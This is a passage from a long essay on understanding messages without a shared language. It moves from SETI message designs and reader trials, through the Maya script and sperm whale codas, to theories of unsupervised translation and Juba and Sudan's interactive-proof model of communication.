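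Callimahos's explanation of Oliver's picture also goes well beyond what is on the grid. The picture shows a male and a female figure beside a sun and eight planets. The male points to the fourth planet, so the figures presumably live there. A wavy line leads from the third planet, and there is a fish. Callimahos concluded that the third planet is covered with water and that the senders must have visited it. The female points to the number six, which he thought might mean that they have six fingers on each hand and so count in twelves. A bracket beside her contains the number eleven. If the unit is the 21-centimetre wavelength of the transmission, she is 2.31 metres tall. Most of these guesses are sensible, but the fish could as easily be a question or a joke.

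In 1974 Drake used the same design for the Arecibo message, which he sent to celebrate improvements to the radio telescope in Puerto Rico. He again drew a human and the solar system, and added the chemistry of DNA, the size of the human population and the telescope itself. According to *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011), the transmission ran at ten digits a second, so it took just under three minutes. Richard Isaacman, then a graduate student, recalls suggesting that Drake move the Earth out of line with the other planets to mark it as home. A receiver who finds the grid and recognises a row of planets must still guess that the one out of line is the sender's home.

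### A message without pictures

Callimahos thought interstellar messages called for "inverse cryptography", meaning symbols designed to be as easy as possible to understand. But according to *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), nobody appears to have tested the Arecibo message on readers before sending it. To run such a test, Michael Busch, a planetary scientist at Caltech, wrote a symbolic message in the tradition of Lincos, and Rachel Reddick, a physicist at Stanford, tried to read it.

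The message was 113,960 digits long, grouped into words of eight digits. Each digit was 0, 1, 2 or 3 and carried two bits. Busch sent each part of the material three times on average, so the message held about 75 kilobits of distinct content. He removed between 10 and 20 percent from the beginning and another 2 percent from the rest, to imitate a telescope that starts receiving late and sometimes breaks down. Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper, and used search-and-replace to fill in the words she had deciphered.

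Reddick first noticed that two words, 00000000 and 00010000, appeared far more often than any others and in almost exactly equal numbers. 00010000 often came immediately before 00000000, but never immediately after it. Brackets follow the same pattern, because every opening bracket has a closing one, a statement often closes just before the next one opens, and nobody writes an empty pair. She correctly concluded that 00000000 was "(" and 00010000 was ")".

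The brackets divided the message into statements, and many of the short ones had the same word on both sides of 01000001. Others had different words on either side of 01000100. Here are four of them, without their brackets:

| As received | Reading |
|---|---|
| 10000003 01000001 10000003 | 3 = 3 |
| 10000000 01000001 20000000 | 0 = −0 |
| 10000001 01000100 20000001 | 1 ≠ −1 |
| 10000001 01000100 10000000 | 1 ≠ 0 |

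Reddick recognised "equals" and "does not equal", then worked out how Busch wrote whole numbers. A word that starts with 1 is positive, and a word that starts with 2 is negative. This explains the second line, because zero is the only number that equals its own negative. The message also avoids one of the ambiguities at the start of Lincos, where "is greater than" could mean "is different from". Busch included both 1 ≠ 0 and 870 ≠ 871, so his sign for "does not equal" can't mean "is greater than" or "is less than".

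Busch introduced arithmetic next. He put each operation before its numbers, as in "+ (1, 1) = 2" and "* (3, 4) = 12", and followed the examples with general rules, such as "* (x, 2) = + (x, x)". Division examples such as 3 / 2 = 1.5 introduced the decimal point. Reddick could then read the values of e and π, followed by the square root of −1 and the formula for solving quadratic equations. The decoded message wrongly gives e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. A reader who didn't know e could still catch the error, because another line gives e squared as 7.38906, and the square of 2.78183 is about 7.74.

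Reddick found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest part, since a sender can transmit three pulses but not a kilogram. Busch started with numbers that are the same in any system of units, such as the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's, which is 1,836.15. He then gave equations that connect these numbers to the Planck units of length, time, mass and so on, which physicists calculate from constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity.

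The number 1,836.15 is hard to interpret because it appears as one more number after a long series of sums. The reader has to realise that it describes matter, and nothing in the arithmetic can confirm this. With π, a reader can at least check that the value fits the equations around it. Only someone who has measured the masses of protons and electrons, and thought of dividing one by the other, will recognise the ratio. Physics may well be the same everywhere, but Busch also needed his reader to have picked out the same numbers as important.

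The rest went quickly. Busch defined particles, then atoms, then molecules. Reddick recognised the formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water, and used them to decode the other chemistry faster. The last part described the Sun, as an object with a mass of 1.989 × 10³⁰ kilograms and a temperature of 5,778 kelvin, and its eight planets. One planet had a lot of oxygen in its atmosphere, and its orbit matched the shifts in the signal's frequency. After about twelve hours, Reddick had accurately decoded the whole message. She had also learned where the sender lived, although the message gave her no reason to wonder what the sender wanted.

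Five undergraduates also tried the message, for up to an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of those also found "equals", "does not equal" and the whole numbers. That is respectable for an hour's work, but none of them reached the physics, so the only evidence that anyone can get through the hardest step comes from one physicist.

The test was not entirely blind either. Reddick knew beforehand that the message did not use a picture grid with prime-numbered sides, so she could skip the first approach that anyone familiar with the Arecibo message would have tried. She also knew what the Sun is made of. For comparison, Reddick also read one of the Cosmic Call messages, which astronomers had sent from Yevpatoria in Ukraine as a series of pictures. She found it trivial, because she only had to change the width of her text editor's window until the pictures appeared. The pictures needed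 about two and a half times as many bits as the test message to convey roughly the same information.

### Two million digits on social media

To reach far more readers, the astrophysicist René Heller posted 1,902,341 zeros and ones on Twitter and Facebook on 26 April 2016, and asked people to imagine that they came from a star 50 light years away (Heller 2017, *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*). The number of digits is 7 × 359 × 757, so they form seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page is a frame that marks the size of a page, the second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four have pictures, each with two enormous numbers at the top that stand for a length and a time.

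Heller measured lengths in a version of the Planck length, which anyone can calculate from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant, a number from quantum theory. Physicists on Earth use two versions of Planck's constant, one 2π times larger than the other. The usual Planck length uses the smaller one, but Heller deliberately used the larger. Some participants noticed that his unit was close to the Planck length but too big by a factor of about 2.5, roughly the square root of 2π. Two civilisations could therefore know the same physics and still choose different "universal" units of length.

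Readers could solve this without knowing any quantum theory. The fourth page shows a wave with a length of 1.6368 × 10³⁴ units written above it. Readers knew the signal's frequency, which gives a wavelength of 66.3 centimetres, and many guessed that the length on the page was this wavelength. The fifth page shows an alien with a length of 6.048 × 10³⁴ units. That is 3.695 times the wavelength, so the alien is 2.45 metres tall.

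The times were more confusing. Heller meant the time on the wave page to be the 50 years that the signal had been travelling, but many people took it for the period of the wave, which is about two billionths of a second. The time on the alien's page is 3.6 times longer, so the alien lives for 180 years on Heller's reading and eight billionths of a second on the other, which at least makes the mistake easy to notice. Heller admitted that the period would have been the more natural choice, and he later posted a hint that readers could recover the 50 years from the wave page.

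Heller received 305 replies by 3 June, including questions, requests for hints, insults and reports of unrelated encounters with aliens. Sixty-six of these, from 71 people, contained the correct solution. He estimated that people had found about half of the correct solutions independently and the rest with help from online discussion and a solution posted on Reddit on 7 May. Few submissions were correct before that date, but most were afterwards. One successful reader also published a sum that others could use to check their answers, help that a real receiver would not get from the sender.

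The challenge is weaker evidence of whether readers knew what the numbers meant, because Heller had asked six questions that pointed them to the answers. One asked for the aliens' typical height and another for their typical lifetime. Without these questions, readers might have taken 180 years above a picture of an alien to be the age of that individual, or the time since its species learned to build radios. Heller accepted that it "remains to be shown" that people would find the right interpretation unprompted. Readers could also find meaning that he had not intended. One pointed out that 359 is the largest prime number below the 360 degrees in a circle, but this was a coincidence.

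### A Sign in Space

The artist Daniela de Paulis gave readers much less help. In May 2023 the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars, transmitted a message she had designed with a small group of astronomers and computer scientists. Radio telescopes on Earth picked it up, and the project, A Sign in Space, put the raw data online. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the rest of the spacecraft's signal. It was an image of white dots on a black background, which they named the Starmap.

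The readers had an image but had not fully worked out the format. ESA describes hundreds of interpretations over the following year, including folded origami and translations into braille and Morse code. Some people saw a mouse, a starfish or an elephant. Nicioli explains in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* (2024) that the designers would neither confirm nor deny any suggestion until somebody sent them the solution. In this respect the project was the most realistic of these trials, since a real sender would probably be too far away to answer.

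Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli found the solution in June 2024. Ken Chaffin had experimented with cellular automata as a hobby for decades and suspected that one had produced the Starmap. His program divided the image into blocks of two by two pixels. Only in blocks with exactly one white pixel, it moved that pixel one place anticlockwise. It then repeated this with the blocks shifted, so that pixels could travel across the image. According to the SETI Institute, after 6,625 steps the image's 625 white pixels formed five diagrams. The diagrams lasted one step, about a tenth of a second on Chaffin's screen, before breaking up.

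Chaffin recognised the diagrams from school chemistry as amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* (De Paulis, 2024) quotes his explanation that each atom is a cluster of one, six, seven or eight pixels, for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and that single or double lines stand for chemical bonds. He called this "absolutely obvious", and the designers later confirmed it, but it is obvious only to someone who has seen such diagrams before. The pixel counts match the number of protons in each atom, which is a fact about the elements, but drawing a bond as a line is a habit of human chemists. Chaffin looked for something familiar, as had the physicist who was hindered by knowledge of iron atoms, but he succeeded because he happened to share his interest with the designers.

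Nobody has established what the five amino acids mean. Chaffin liked the idea that they represent panspermia, the theory that life spreads through the universe, and his daughter suggested that the senders might just be saying hello. Even the order of events is uncertain, because the rule works equally well backwards. The message shows molecules falling apart if the amino acids come first, but assembling if the Starmap does. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026), a review of a large search for extraterrestrial signals, mentions the project only as a test of detecting and following up a signal. De Paulis has said that she is more interested in how people look for a meaning than in the solution, so there may be no right answer.

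### Eyesight and schooling

Heller included pictures because he thought symbols alone could show how a language is put together but not what its words refer to. Busch's message is a partial counterexample, since it identified water and the Sun by their composition and measurements. This method works well for things physicists measure, but it is hard to see how it could identify a greeting. The case for pictures therefore remains fairly strong, provided the receiver can read them.

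Callimahos assumed that all higher forms of life have sight or something equivalent. Douglas Vakoch, who leads a group that designs interstellar messages, disagrees. In a magazine article reposted in *wisdom of week 8* (2017), he says Drake's design "plays into the bias that vision is universal among intelligent life". He has also argued that pictures depend on convention, so even a receiver with eyes might misread them. Göran Sonesson, in *Preparations for Discussing Constructivism with a Martian*, reports an example that both Vakoch and Michael Arbib used. If a receiver lays out Drake's puzzle upside down, the human figure has its legs in the air, and only someone who already knows what humans look like would recognize it.

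Sonesson, who studies signs and pictures, thinks that convention matters less than this suggests. A person who slowly turns a picture round will eventually see the figure appear. He cites an experiment in which a 19-month-old could interpret pictures on first seeing them, and notes that people from cultures without pictures quickly make sense of them. But he attributes this to the way humans perceive the world, which evolved on Earth. People see a line as the edge of an object and a flat surface as representing something solid, and a being from elsewhere might do neither. This is arguably a worse problem for a sender than Vakoch's version, because a sender can try to teach a convention they know about but may never notice a habit that every human shares.

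All the readers in these trials had those habits, and most had studied the same science as the senders. About half of Heller's successful readers gave a bachelor's degree or a PhD as their highest qualification, mostly in natural science, and none lived in Africa, China or India. Heller acknowledged that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth. It would need two civilisations that had developed modern astronomy independently, and global communication now links the human cultures that have astronomers. The trials are therefore better at exposing bad designs than at confirming good ones. If scientists who share the sender's senses and training cannot read a message, an alien is unlikely to do better, but their success would not show that an alien could read it.

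The readers also already knew that they had a message. Drake said so in his covering note, and Heller also told his readers that the pulses stood for binary digits. Sonesson considers this the main problem, because a receiver has no reason to look for a grid or anything else until it suspects that somebody is trying to communicate. An astronomer who picked up Drake's 551 digits without the note would first have to decide whether anyone had sent them.

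## Maya inscriptions and sperm whale calls: reading a sender who is not teaching

Freudenthal, Drake and Busch tried to write messages that strangers could understand. Someone who finds an old inscription or records an animal's calls gets no such help, because the sender was addressing others who already knew the language. Astronomers would be in the same position if they overheard aliens talking among themselves.

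### The Maya script

People who search for extraterrestrial signals have often compared their task to medieval Europe's recovery of Greek science, because both involve one-way messages from the distant past. The anthropologist Ben Finney, who worked with NASA's SETI researchers in the 1980s, thought this comparison made the task seem far too easy, since Byzantine and Arab scholars had never stopped studying the Greek texts. In a chapter of Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), he and the historian Jerry Bentley examined the Maya script instead. The Maya carved it on monuments in southern Mexico and Central America between about AD 250 and 900, and the explorers who found the ruins in the nineteenth century could not read it.

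Scholars learned to read the Maya numbers first. The Abbé Brasseur de Bourbourg discovered a manuscript by Diego de Landa, a sixteenth-century bishop of Yucatan, who had copied the Maya signs for days and months and written their names in Spanish letters. In the 1860s Brasseur used it to work out the basics of the numerals and calendar. A dot stands for one and a bar for five, so two bars and three dots make thirteen. The Maya counted in twenties, had a sign for zero, and tracked the cycles of the Sun, the Moon and Venus. Scholars could check their readings against these cycles. Venus returns to the same position relative to the Sun about every 584 days, so a table that advances in steps of 584 days is probably about Venus.

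Landa also recorded what he took to be a Maya alphabet, but Brasseur had much less success with it. For each Spanish letter, Landa's informants had apparently given him a sign for a sound roughly like the letter's name, as if an English speaker asked to draw the letter B had drawn a bee. Brasseur read the signs as letters, and his translations were mostly wrong.

Many later scholars thought that Maya signs conveyed ideas directly rather than representing speech. Europeans had long believed the same of Egyptian hieroglyphs, until Jean-François Champollion proved them wrong in the 1820s. He used the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in Greek and two Egyptian scripts, and his knowledge of Coptic, a language descended from ancient Egyptian. Yet as late as 1950, Eric Thompson, an influential Maya specialist, held that the signs outside the calendar stood for mystical and mythological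 concepts, so anyone who believed him had no reason to learn a Mayan language.

Finney and Bentley think early success with numbers made this mistake harder to correct. A reader can understand three dots without knowing the Maya word for three, so numerals convey an idea without depending on a particular language. Scholars who could read only numerals and dates might easily suppose that the other signs worked the same way and dealt with the same subjects. A carved altar at Copan shows sixteen of the city's kings, but some scholars took it to show an astronomical congress whose delegates were reconciling the cycles of the Sun and Moon.

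The Russian epigrapher Yuri Knorozov found a better approach in 1952, arguing that each sign stood for either a syllable or a morpheme, the smallest unit of speech with a meaning. A reader can therefore sound out a word and look for a similar one in the Mayan languages, which most of today's three million or so Maya still speak. Thompson's influence held this approach back for years, but scholars can now read the inscriptions fairly well. Most of the inscriptions concern kings, dynasties and wars.

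Michael Coe, the Maya specialist whose account Finney and Bentley follow, concluded that nobody has ever translated a script without knowing the language behind it. His example was Etruscan, which can be read but "has never been translated". It survives in more than 10,000 funerary inscriptions, and scholars can pronounce the words because the letters resemble early Greek ones. But the few parallel texts in known languages are short, and none has made translation possible as the Rosetta Stone did for Egyptian.

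The Maya case gives some support to starting from arithmetic, as Lincos does, because scholars understood the numerals decades before anything else. But they needed Landa's manuscript to get started, and the numerals did not lead them to the language. When Finney presented the case at a conference in Jerusalem in 1994, members of the audience lectured him on prime numbers and physical constants. They had a point, because no Maya scribe was trying to lead a foreigner from numbers to words by small steps, as Freudenthal was. The astronomer Jean Heidmann then suggested that aliens could transmit their encyclopedia and leave the rest to the receiver's computers. This reply is weaker because an encyclopedia, like a Maya monument and unlike Lincos, is written for readers who already know the language.

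The Maya were human, so the decipherment of their inscriptions can't show whether people could understand a mind that divides up the world differently. Knorozov and his successors already knew what a king was and only had to find out how the Maya wrote about one.

### Sperm whale codas

Nobody has yet deciphered the calls of sperm whales. Researchers have no equivalent of Landa's record of Maya signs, and no related language that people already know. The whales communicate in codas, bursts of 3 to 40 clicks that usually last less than two seconds. They exchange codas while socialising and between deep dives for food. One common coda in the eastern Caribbean, which researchers write as 1+1+3, has five clicks separated by two long gaps and then two short ones.

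Much of the recent research comes from Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales of one Caribbean clan, recorded off Dominica between 2005 and 2018. Earlier researchers had sorted these codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues described them by four features instead:

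- Rhythm is the pattern of gaps between clicks, ignoring how long the whole coda lasts. They counted 18 rhythms.
- Tempo is the coda's total duration, which clusters around five values.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end, which appears in 4 percent of codas.
- Rubato is a gradual change in duration from one coda to the next.

If rubato can be rising, falling or absent, these features allow 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 combinations. A choice among 540 equally likely options carries about 9.1 bits of information, compared with 4.4 bits for a choice among 21. Only about 143 combinations appear frequently in the recordings, and a choice among those carries at most 7.2 bits. These figures are upper limits on what a coda could convey. They don't show that codas have meanings we could translate, since drum solos also vary in rhythm and tempo without having such meanings.

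The whales seem to respond to some of these variations. When two whales' codas overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that did not overlap.

Codas differ in sound as well as timing. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) analysed the 1,214 codas that met their criteria, out of 1,375 from whales wearing recording tags. Some codas had one resonant frequency below 10 kilohertz, at about 5,780 hertz, and others had two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 hertz. They named the first kind "a" and the second "i", after human vowels. In 78 percent of codas, all the clicks were of one kind, which suggests that the whales control the difference. The frequencies varied with depth, but both kinds of coda occurred at a range of depths.

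This changes which calls count as the same message. One exchange that earlier researchers would have written down as a repeated 1+1+3 turned out to alternate between "a" and "i". *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026), a study of 1,952 codas, also stresses that codas with similar timing may sound different. The receiver of Lincos at least has pauses to mark where one item ends and the next begins. Whale researchers are still finding out which differences between calls matter to a whale, and they may be grouping together calls that a whale would never confuse.

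The whales' exchanges may not even be conversations. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, reanalysed the data from Sharma and colleagues using tests registered in advance. If whales take turns, one whale should often begin within two seconds of another's finishing. This happened in 13.6 percent of 1,125 pairs of successive codas, compared with 23.4 percent when a computer shuffled the intervals between each whale's own codas. Codas overlapped in 25.4 percent of pairs, compared with about 16 percent in the shuffled data. So the whales tended either to call at the same time or to wait longer than expected by chance, which sounds more like singing together than talking. The finding depends on the whales having been within about 750 metres of each other on average, because sound takes time to reach the recorder.

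The best-established meaning of codas is social. Whales in different clans use different sets of codas, which they probably learn from each other. Simms (2026), in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'*, reports that the Mediterranean population might be splitting into two groups with their own dialects. Some codas also carry information about who is calling, although *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) notes that the common 1+1+3 type did not reliably distinguish individuals within a family unit. Understanding codas at this level is like being able to tell a Glaswegian from a Londoner by accent without understanding English.

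According to National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026), a study of nearly 1,400 codas from 15 whales found that they used more "a" codas, and shorter codas, when ships were near. Beguš said this might be "the first glimpse of meaning in those vowels". David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, said it was unknown whether the whales were talking about the boats or just reacting to the noise. A reaction to the noise seems at least as likely, since people in a noisy bar also change how they speak without discussing the noise. Honeybee dances indicate the direction and distance of food, which a researcher can check by going to look for it, but Beguš and colleagues say that nobody has yet established that any sperm whale coda refers to anything.

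### Ruling out translators that produce nonsense

Perhaps someone could translate the calls from recordings alone, without knowing what the whales were doing. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out conditions under which this is possible. They start from the observation that a wrong translation eventually produces something implausible. Suppose a translator mistakes "reef" for "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" sounds fine until the speaker mentions all the turtles there, because turtles don't live at that depth.

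In their theory, a translator is a rule that turns each source message into a different English text. One of the candidate translators is correct, meaning it gives the translations that a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. The theory also needs a prior, which assigns each English text a probability based on how plausible it is as a translation. For each candidate, the method multiplies together the prior probabilities of its translations of all the recorded messages, and it picks the candidate with the highest product. A candidate is therefore eliminated if even one of its translations has a probability of zero.

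Goldwasser and colleagues' "common nonsense" model simplifies this by making every text either sensible or nonsensical, with all the sensible ones equally likely. Their simulation had 100,000 source sentences, a million target sentences and 100,000 randomly generated translators, one of which was correct. Suppose half of the target sentences are nonsense. The correct translator never produces nonsense. A wrong one translates each message into a random target sentence, so its chance of producing no nonsense is 1 in 2 after one message, 1 in 4 after two and 1 in 1,024 after ten. Ruling out every translator that produces nonsense would therefore leave about 98 wrong ones after ten messages, and probably none after twenty.

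If a fraction α of sentences is nonsense, the expected number of wrong translators left after m messages is 99,999 × (1 − α)^m. The table gives this number, followed by the average error of all remaining translators, including the correct one.

| Messages | 10% nonsense | 20% nonsense | 50% nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34,867 (over 99%) | 10,737 (over 99%) | 98 (99%) |
| 20 | 12,158 (over 99%) | 1,153 (over 99%) | 0.1 (5%) |
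| 50 | 515 (over 99%) | 1.4 (47%) | 0 (0%) |
| 100 | 2.7 (65%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

The error hardly falls at first, because a random translator gets practically every sentence wrong and one correct candidate among hundreds barely lowers the average. It then drops quickly once only a few candidates remain. If no sentence is nonsense, the messages never rule out any candidates. In simulations with up to 100 messages, error also fell as messages accumulated and was lower when there was more nonsense.

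Real candidates would not be random, so Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any set of translators fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (6/α) × max(1/m, 16/|T|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ)

Here |T| is the number of different texts in the source language, before the nonsense is removed, and |Θ| is the number of candidate translators. With half the sentences nonsense, 100,000 candidates and δ set at 1 percent, the bound is about 215 × max(1/m, 16/|T|). After 1,000 messages it guarantees an error of no more than 21.5 percent, which is much weaker than the table suggests. The bound also has to cover translators that are nearly correct. One that only swaps "left" and "right" would produce nonsense very rarely, so it might take a long time to catch.

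Beyond 6,250 messages, the term 16/|T| determines the guarantee, which stays at 3.4 percent however many recordings are added. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a lower bound of log|Θ| / (c × α × min(m, |T|)), where c is a constant. For some sets of candidates, no method can do better than this, because the messages leave ambiguities that the data can't resolve.

It is hard to say how favourable these results are for whales. If whales had only 143 messages, one for each frequent coda combination, the bound would be well over 100 percent and guarantee nothing. If each message were a pair of codas, there would be 143 × 143 = 20,449 messages, and the best bound would fall to about 17 percent. But this helps only if the order of codas matters to the whales. *Rhythm of the Deep* looks for one sign of that by testing whether the previous two codas predict the next one better than the last coda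 alone.

The number of candidates is also a problem. Singling out one translator among 100,000 takes 17 bits, but one of the best translation systems for human languages had about 5 billion adjustable numbers. Even if each of those took only one bit to specify, the bound would guarantee nothing until there were about 40 billion messages, and Sharma and colleagues had 8,719 codas. The encouraging numbers in the table therefore depend on having few candidates. This doesn't prove that the project will fail, because a whale translator may be much simpler than one for human languages, and the bound may be very loose.

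Languages that build messages out of reusable parts are easier to translate, because a translator only has to match the parts. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". A reader has four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea". The reader suspects that three of them match the Welsh ones. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English. "Eog" is the only other animal that appears with "siarc", as "salmon" is with "sharks", so it means "salmon", and "bennog" must mean "herring".

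The Welsh example didn't require anyone to point at a fish. Researchers have tried something similar with neural networks, matching their internal spaces without paired examples. In Goldwasser and colleagues' model of such languages, a richer web of relations makes up for less agreement between the two sides. There were fewer errors in their simulations, which used up to ten words, when the source language had more words. But some errors remain even with unlimited data, because two parts of the web may have the same structure. The Welsh example also works only because Welsh and English speakers agree about what sharks eat.

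### What a whale might sensibly say

The common nonsense model assumes that the prior never gives a correct translation a probability of zero. It is safe enough to rule out "I died 3 times tomorrow", which is nonsense whoever says it. Other judgements depend more on the speaker. GPT-3, the language model Goldwasser and colleagues used, rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times as likely as "I just ate a giant squid". Adding "A sperm whale said:" in front made the squid over 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger. That is clearly an improvement, but GPT-3 learned about whales from human writing, and people have never known what whales talk about.

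Suppose 5 percent of whales' messages strike people as absurd. The correct translator then has a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 messages without being ruled out and an 8 percent chance of getting through 50, so collecting more data makes the method more likely to reject it. A less strict method, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues use for the Welsh kind of language, gives absurd texts a low probability instead of zero. The correct translator then only has to produce sensible text more often than its rivals do. This method could still work if whales had quite a few strange beliefs, provided most of what they said made sense to people.

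Strange concepts are a more serious problem than strange beliefs. Sperm whales find their way by echolocation, and may have words for what they hear that have no English equivalent. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the mermaid might then translate a whole conversation as "(something about echolocation)". But their main theorems assume that English can express everything the source language can, and that different messages get different translations. They leave for future work the case where two languages only partly overlap, which is the case that matters for a mind with a different ontology.

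A translator might also replace the whales' concepts with human ones without any sign that it has done so. Suppose a coda refers to what Quine would call an undetached squid part. A translator that renders it as "squid" will score better than one that gets it right, because English speakers often talk about squid and hardly ever about undetached squid parts. Like Davidson's principle of charity, the prior favours the translation on which whales say roughly what people would say in their place. This is a reasonable way to choose between translations if whales think about squid much as people do. If they don't, the translation may be wrong but will still be in fluent English. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a similar worry, that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

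*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test, ShufflEval, meant to catch at least the worst translators. The translator works on each turn of an exchange without seeing the others. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the more coherent version. If the translator makes everything up, the model should pick the original order no more often than chance, because invented turns won't fit together better in that order than in any other.

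They tried the test on human languages for which they had reference translations. Fifteen language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little online text, and the models' average scores on ShufflEval correlated at 0.96 with scores based on the reference translations. For individual articles, the correlation was only 0.54. With ten invented languages, which GPT-5 had designed to be very unlike human ones, the correlation across translators was 0.78. But the translators had a description of each invented language, and no one has such a description of whale communication.

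A perfect translator can also fail the test if the animals' messages don't depend on each other. Paradise and colleagues imagine a herd of cows repeating "I'm here. Where are you?", which reads the same in any order. The test also needs messages that come in separate turns, and Cordivari's results suggest that whales often don't take turns. The test would probably still pass a translator that swapped "left" and "right" throughout, since the story would be just as coherent.

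Other researchers want evidence from the animals themselves. Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize* describes the "Dolittle Test" of Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi, who argue that a claim to have understood an animal needs controlled experiments that measure its response. Sharma and colleagues also think that research on the meaning of codas will require playing them to wild whales. Paradise and colleagues are more reluctant to use playback because it can harm animals. In one experiment, male sperm whales that heard killer whale calls broke off their dives and clustered together.

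Paradise and colleagues also argue that playback may be unnecessary at this stage. They calculate that if one observation costs 1/2,400 as much as one experiment, a researcher who only observes can spend a quarter as much as an experimenter and still come within 0.05 of the experimenter's result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale measures how plausible a translation looks, either by itself or alongside facts such as where the whales were, so it measures accuracy only if plausible translations tend to be true. Paradise and colleagues accept that experiments may be worth more for fine distinctions and for questions about what would happen in other circumstances. Quine's linguist had to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations for much the same reason, and a researcher who has only recordings can't do that.

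## Two strangers with a task: a theory of communication without a shared language

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. Unlike a Maya sculptor or a recorded whale, both beings can answer back. In the paper's story, an extraterrestrial named Alice contacts Bob, who lives on Earth, by radio. Juba and Sudan also had in mind the more everyday problem that a computer can't use a new printer until somebody who understands both machines writes a driver for it.

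Juba and Sudan first had to decide what would count as success. They concluded that no method could be guaranteed to recover the correct dictionary, because Alice and Bob, like the whale translators, might never notice that theirs swapped "left" with "right". They instead counted a conversation as a success if Bob gets what he wants from it. In their first model, he wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question.

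### Checking an answer from someone cleverer

Bob is an ordinary computer that can toss coins. His running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice has no such limit. Suppose Bob wants to know whether Red can force a win from a position in the board game Hex, on a board hundreds of cells wide. He doesn't have time to try every line of play. A computer with unlimited time could try them all using little memory, because it could erase each line before starting the next.

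PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Hex is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in this class and Bob can quickly rewrite any other problem in the class as a question about a Hex position.

Bob can use an interactive proof to check answers that he could never have found himself. Suppose he is colour-blind and Alice tells him that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice says whether he swapped them. If she couldn't tell the balls apart, she would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 1,048,576.

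An interactive proof is a series of questions that a checker puts to a prover. An honest prover can usually satisfy the checker, while a prover defending a false claim will usually fail, however clever it is. Repeating the questioning makes mistakes as rare as the checker likes. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and others, showed that the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. Alice can therefore convince Bob that Red wins if they share a language.

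### Trying one interpreter after another

An interactive proof protects a checker who understands the prover but doesn't trust it. Juba and Sudan's Bob may well trust Alice, but he doesn't understand her. To Bob, a misunderstood answer is no different from a lie, so a test that catches lies will also catch misunderstandings. He proceeds as follows:

1. He lists all possible interpreters. An interpreter is a program that turns a Hex position into messages for Alice and turns her replies into a yes or a no. Bob can list them without knowing anything about Alice, because a program is just a string of symbols.
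2. He picks an interpreter, a time limit and a possible answer, such as "Red wins".
3. He runs an interactive proof that Red wins, with Alice as the prover. Working out the prover's best reply at each step is itself a PSPACE problem, so Bob can rewrite it as another Hex position and put that to Alice through the interpreter.
4. He repeats the proof many times. If most of the runs succeed, he accepts that Red wins. If not, he tries another combination.

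Some interpreters would run for ever, so Bob works in phases. In the fifth phase he gives the first five interpreters 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units of time, respectively. Each new phase doubles these times and adds another interpreter. Meanwhile he runs a very slow program that solves the position without Alice, so he will finish eventually even if she doesn't help.

Nearly all the interpreters produce rubbish. Checking it takes Bob time, but it almost never passes the proof, so it rarely misleads him. Juba and Sudan proved that for any PSPACE-complete problem, a single Bob can get the right answer from every "helpful" Alice. Alice is helpful if some efficient program, which Bob doesn't need to know, could get right answers from her, whatever anyone has said to her before.

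The clause about earlier messages rules out an Alice who secretly tosses a coin each round to decide whether to reverse her answer, since her answers would be useful only to someone who knew the tosses. It also rules out an Alice who takes offence and stops replying, which matters because Bob will send her a huge number of meaningless messages. The model also assumes that the two take turns and know when a message has ended. Juba and Sudan accept that these assumptions could be questioned for beings on different planets.

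Bob does avoid one weakness of Lincos. Juba and Sudan complained that Freudenthal had no general way to tell how many examples make a concept obvious. Bob never has to decide whether he has seen enough examples, because he checks the answer.

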